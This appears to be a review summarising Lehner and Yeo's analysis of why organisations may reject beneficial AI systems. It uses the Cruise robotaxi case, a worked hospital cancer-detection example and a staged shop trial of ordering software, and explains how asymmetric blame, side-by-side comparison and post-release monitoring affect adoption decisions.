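Lehner and Yeo open with the case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023, Cruise published a comparison in which its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the person about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Lehner and Yeo attribute this outcome to an error no human driver would have made. That error is only part of the explanation, because California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety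 information.

Lehner and Yeo's medical example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. With the AI's help, clinicians find 25 cancers they would have missed and miss 10 they would have found. Based on patient outcomes alone, expected utility per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40. But reviewers usually investigate missed cancers and rarely ask why a clinician found one. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers identify 80% of the misses the AI caused, each of which reduces the hospital's utility by 30, and only 1% of the discoveries it made possible. Including these effects lowers expected utility to 0.152, which is below the 0.18 expected without the AI, so the hospital does better without it even though patients do worse.

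The result depends on the assumptions. If the penalty were 26 instead of 30, the hospital would do slightly better with the AI. A hospital that rejects the AI in this example is maximising its own objective, which differs from its patients' interests because of how reviews and lawsuits treat the two kinds of error. The example therefore doesn't show that hospitals should reject such tools.

Changing how people use the AI can bring the two closer together. In the simulation, when clinicians ignored the AI's confident negative readings and accepted only its confident positive ones, the maximum gain in outcomes fell from 0.078 to 0.066, but the penalty for misses caused by the AI almost disappeared. For software that predicts reoffending, Lehner and Yeo suggest showing parole boards a new algorithm's advice beside the old one's. If the new algorithm replaces the old one, the public hears only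 about crimes that the old one would have prevented. With both in use, the old one's mistakes are visible too.

A side-by-side trial also lets the owner gather evidence before committing to the new system. Suppose a chain of 100 shops has a new ordering program that, unknown to anyone, earns 20 less per shop per day than the old one. The chain first runs the program without using its orders, to catch faults such as ordering zero every morning. It then lets the program place real orders in ten randomly chosen shops for 20 days. If results are independent across shops and days, the measured shortfall will typically be about 2.7 times its standard error, which is enough to stop the release. The trial costs 4,000 in lost profit, while running the program in every shop for 20 days would have cost 40,000. The chain should decide in advance what result would end the trial, because a manager who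 has paid for the program will be tempted to wait for better numbers.

A small trial provides little evidence about rare disasters. If none occurs in those 200 shop-days, the chain can be 95% confident only that they happen less than about once in 67 shop-days, and at that rate 100 shops would have about three every two days. A trial can also end before customers have learned to exploit the program. The chain therefore has to keep monitoring after the full release, and it helps to leave a few shops on the old program for comparison. If profits later fall in all the shops, the cause is probably the market. If they fall only in the shops with the new program, the chain can switch it off.
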